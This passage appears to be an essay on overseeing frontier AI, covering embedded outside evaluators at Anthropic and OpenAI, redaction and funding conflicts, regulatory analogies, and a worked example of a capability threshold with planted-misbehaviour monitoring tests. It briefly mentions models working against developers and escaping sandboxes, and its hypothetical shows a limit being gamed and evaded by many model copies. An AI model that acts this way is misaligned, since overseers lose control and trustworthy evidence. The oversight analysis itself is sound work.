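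Requiring a human to sign off on an AI's recommendations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI adviser is right 99 percent of the time and an official is right 80 percent of the time. The official wastes the adviser's skill if she always follows her own judgement, and adds nothing if she always defers. She can improve on the adviser only by spotting which recommendations are wrong, and that becomes harder as the gap in accuracy grows.

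Most Americans would want a human involved in reading their medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate than people. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll, 81 percent wanted both an AI and a human, and only 3 percent wanted the AI alone. If so few people would trust a proven AI to read a scan by itself, a government would find it hard to defend a limit that an AI had set for everyone.

The adviser would probably also come from a company whose products it was helping to restrict. Using models from several companies would help more than using many copies of one model, which wouldn't give independent opinions, but models trained on similar data may still share blind spots.

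AI advice is safest where people can check it without being as capable as the AI. For example, if a system searches a company's records and finds an undeclared training run, an inspector can confirm the finding. A law could also let AI advice tighten a limit but not loosen it. A monitoring system might trigger a short halt, which people would then review.

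## Checking, enforcing and changing a limit

In 1974 Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. Montana, which previously had no daytime limit, fined drivers who broke the new one in daylight $5 and kept the violation off their driving records. The state's choice of penalty determined how much the federal limit mattered there.

A company could ignore a limit on AI even more easily, because nobody outside can see that a model has passed a capability threshold. Outside evaluators need access to the company's models and records, enough skill and independence to judge them, and the freedom to publish what they find. Someone must also be able to order the work stopped, punish a company that carries on, and hear appeals. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or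 resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

### What the evaluators can see

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. Embedded evaluators can look at a model while the company is still training it.

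In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR this kind of access, along with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their work has already shown why access matters. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that using AI had sped up its own research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

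METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors in November. Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody forced it to, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

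| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI speeds up research, among other risks | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, with six staff for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
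| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

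Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, which would probably make a worried engineer hesitate to get in touch. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

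### Who controls the report

The companies' control over publication has loosened in the past year. In November 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) but didn't. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, METR's embedded team can publish without facing a veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

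But the power to redact a report can have much of the effect of a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and tell readers when a conclusion depended on something they couldn't see. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason to redact, since publishing a faster training method would defeat the purpose of a limit. But it also means the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR found hard to interpret.

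Unlike accountants, AI evaluators have no agreed methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

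Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Such a disclosure is a useful warning, but readers can't tell from "OpenAI declined to confirm one finding" whether the finding was trivial or alarming.

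Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report, including anything on internal-only models. Having this appeal is much better than having none, and the committee is meant to be independent of management. But it still belongs to the organisation being assessed, and no public official gets the same report.

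### Access that rests on law

The bank examiners in Amodei's comparison have a legal right to see a bank's records and question its staff, and the bank can't choose its examiners. They can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, and their agency can fine it or remove its executives. METR has none of these powers. No American law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to admit evaluators, so either company could end the arrangement. The law that Amodei proposed in November would make access compulsory.

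Bank examiners are weaker in one respect, because their reports are confidential. The public sees more of METR's work than it does of theirs.

Legal powers also achieve little if officials hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had spotted serious weaknesses in how the bank managed its risks, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

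### Pay, staffing and revolving doors

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to please it. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. A harsh report could damage both business relationships. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet.

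METR and Transluce avoid the problem by refusing payment. METR is funded by donations, has never taken money from AI companies, and can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use large amounts of free computing from these companies, which it would otherwise have to buy. Transluce's staff take no pay for the pilot, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs.

Independence on these terms keeps evaluators small. In August, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from six months of fundraising. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. The evaluator with the closest commercial ties could therefore end up with the most staff.

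Karpf thinks low pay creates its own conflict of interest. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators sit beside people with the same skills and earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. Evaluators who hope to be hired there may hesitate to write a damning report about it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to step aside if it were held to the standards that accountants have to meet.

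METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't remove the temptation these conflicts create. OpenAI's protocol adds cooling-off periods. Banking is stricter, since the law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. Banks also fund their own supervision through compulsory fees, so they can't withhold money over a finding they dislike. A levy on AI companies could work the same way, and would let evaluators pay enough to keep good staff.

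Gyges wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded team. METR's findings about the August report also suggest that friendly evaluators can still embarrass a company. But that report contained no request for Anthropic to stop anything, and nobody knows what METR or Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a training run worth billions of dollars had to end.

### How Boeing came to check itself

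A government that made these checks compulsory would still need people who could do them. The Federal Aviation Administration had full legal authority over Boeing, but in 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the certification work itself would take 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Instead, about 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing engineers who checked designs on the agency's behalf.

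Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down automatically. After early test flights, the company let the software move the tail about four times as far, and the FAA staff who had assessed the first version didn't fully understand the change. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing had tested it properly. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the engineers who did this checking, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

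The FAA relied so heavily on the expertise of aircraft manufacturers' engineers that it no longer knew which questions to ask. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by accepting a company's summary of its own tests, or by relying on evaluators who see only the models the company selects. It can use outside experts more safely if it has enough experts of its own to repeat a sample of the tests, and if the regulator, not the company, decides whether the outside experts keep their jobs.

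Even good information did not lead the FAA to ground the Boeing 737 MAX promptly. After the first crash in October 2018, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second plane crashed in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

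### Halts, penalties and appeals

An American mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the affected part of a mine at once, and it stays closed until an inspector finds that the danger has passed. The owner can challenge the order before an independent commission, but the miners stay out in the meantime.

A regulator could stop a training run based on an evaluator's evidence. It would be better for a public official to have this power than the evaluator, because voters and courts have some control over officials and almost none over a nonprofit evaluator. Employees might also speak more freely to an evaluator who can't shut down their project.

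A company ordered to halt deserves a written reason and a quick hearing, because a mistaken halt could be expensive. If idle chips cost the company $10 million a day, two weeks would cost it $140 million. Anthropic had neither an agreed deadline nor a clear way to appeal when the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June. People who think a regulator has wrongly allowed a training run should be able to appeal too, because otherwise only those who want to go faster can get a decision reversed.

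Appeals can also weaken a rule. Until 2013, violations that a mine owner was still contesting didn't count towards the pattern of offences that brought tougher enforcement. This gave owners good reason to contest almost everything, and the cases piled up. A company that appeals against a halt on AI training should not be allowed to resume training until it wins.

The penalty for ignoring a limit has to outweigh the profit. Suppose a company would gain $5 billion by secretly training past a threshold and has a 25 percent chance of being caught. A fine deters it only if

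0.25 × fine > $5 billion,

which means a fine of more than $20 billion. If embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection to 80 percent, $6.25 billion is enough. Better access therefore lets a government use smaller fines, which courts are more likely to uphold and companies can actually pay.

Fines also need to apply whenever a company crosses the threshold, even if nothing goes wrong. A company that expects to be bankrupt or extinct after a disaster has little reason to fear a fine for causing one. Removing executives or withdrawing permission to train may work better than a fine, which shareholders pay rather than the people who made the decision.

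### When to loosen a limit

Regulators can loosen a limit as evidence accumulates, as the FAA did for twin-engine airliners, for example. For decades, American rules kept most of these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA allowed 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines shut down no more than about once in 20,000 hours of running, and in 1988 it allowed 180 minutes for those whose engines shut down no more than about once in 50,000. Airlines had to gain experience at one level before moving to the next.

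Engine shutdowns are common enough to count and rarely kill anyone, but loss of control over a superintelligence might happen only once. Regulators would therefore have to count lesser failures, such as escapes from a sandbox or misbehaviour that monitoring missed, and companies would have to report them even when they did no harm. One model's record is also a weaker guide to the next model than one engine's record is to another engine of the same design. A year without incidents is a reason to take a small, reversible step past the threshold, but not to abolish it.

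The timing of a revision can show whether it was made because of new evidence or to meet a schedule. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The seals in one booster failed in the cold, and all seven astronauts died. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, because otherwise nobody would dare to make them strict. But he thinks the bar for changing them should be much higher when a company is about to release something.

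For the same reason, a company that stands to gain from a looser limit shouldn't be the sole judge of whether to allow it. Even an honest company may find its own evidence more convincing when a launch is a week away. The company should be able to propose the change and supply the data, but someone with no stake in the launch should decide.

Tightening a limit can be easier than loosening it. If a new drug is an imminent hazard to public safety, the US government can ban it for two years with 30 days' notice and without the usual procedure. To make the ban permanent, it has to complete that procedure. An AI regulator could likewise lower a threshold in an emergency and then have a few months to persuade a broader body to keep it there.

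Expiry dates are useful for emergency measures like this and for permission to go past a threshold, but they are dangerous for the limit itself. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. If a limit on AI expired the same way, a company could end it by delaying the vote to renew it. If a company's permission to go past a threshold expired, the company would have to come back with new evidence.

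Supermajority rules make a limit harder to loosen but also block some safe models. Suppose a panel of nine votes on whether a model is safe enough, and each member independently has a 30 percent chance of being wrong.

| Votes needed | Approves an unsafe model | Approves a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 46% |

Requiring seven votes nearly eliminates wrong approvals, but the panel would then reject more than half of the safe models. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a wrong approval would be, and it probably is worth it for a step that could cause extinction. These figures overstate the protection, since panel members who read the same misleading report would tend to make the same mistake.

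### One threshold, run twice

For example, a limit on AI that can do research by itself might require a company to stop training a model once the model completes more than half of 40 month-long research projects. The company could resume only after outsiders or other checkers find that its monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 planted examples of misbehaviour.

| Decision | Company holds every role | Roles divided |
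|---|---|---|
| Choose the measure | Company's safety team | Government testing institute |
| Set the tolerable number of misses | Chief executive | Legislature |
| Prove safety | Safety team must convince executives of a danger | Company must prove safety |
| Test the model | Safety team | Embedded evaluators, paid from a levy |
| Decide what to publish | Executives | Evaluators, with the regulator ruling on redactions |
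| Order a halt | Chief executive | Chief executive, or the regulator for 14 days; a licensing commission for longer |
| Impose a penalty | Nobody | A court |
| Hear appeals | Company's board | An independent tribunal |
| Tighten in an emergency | Chief executive | Regulator, for 60 days |
| Loosen the limit | Chief executive and board | Commission, by seven votes of nine |

In the first version, the safety team proposes the threshold in January and the chief executive approves it. In June a half-trained model completes 22 of the 40 projects, or 55 percent. Somebody points out that five of the projects resemble problems in the training data. The model completed all five, so the team drops them, and the score falls to 17 out of 35, or 49 percent. The monitoring catches only 91 of the 100 examples, but that no longer matters because the model is officially below the threshold.

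The company reports that the model didn't reach the threshold. One engineer complains to the board, which asks the safety team and gets the same figure, 49 percent. In September the company revises the limit to 70 percent of the projects, citing three months without an incident. Nobody has lied, and there was a fair argument for dropping the five projects, but everyone who could have questioned it worked for a company that wanted to continue.

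With the roles divided, the model gets the same 22 out of 40. The company asks to drop the five projects, but the institute refuses because it set the exclusion rules before the test. The evaluators report that the monitoring caught only 91 examples, and the regulator halts the run. The company appeals, the tribunal upholds the halt, and the commission extends it. Four months later, the improved monitoring catches 97. The commission votes seven to two to let training continue, but only for this model and for one year.

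The next model completes only 18 of the 40 projects, so it is below the threshold. But the company has started running thousands of copies that divide the work among themselves and together do most of its research. The evaluators notice within a week and tell the regulator. The regulator can't order a halt, because the limit applies to what one model can do alone, and its emergency power lets it change only the number of projects, not the kind of test. The institute needs five months to write a better test, and by then the company has trained two successors.

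The limit has failed even though each body did its job. The legislature could prevent a repeat by letting the regulator stop any training run for 60 days when evaluators find a serious danger that the test missed. Officials could abuse such a broad power, as critics feared in June, so the regulator would have to publish its reasons and the tribunal would have to hear an appeal within days.

The commission could also fail in the opposite way, by blocking models even when the evidence for them is good. Any three of its nine members can block every approval, and they might do so for years if they oppose AI altogether. Companies would then lobby the legislature to abolish the commission, and patients waiting for new medicines might join them. The legislature could instead let the three delay an approval for six months, after which five votes would be enough. That would keep the commission working,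 but a company with five members on its side could get a dangerous model approved by waiting six months.
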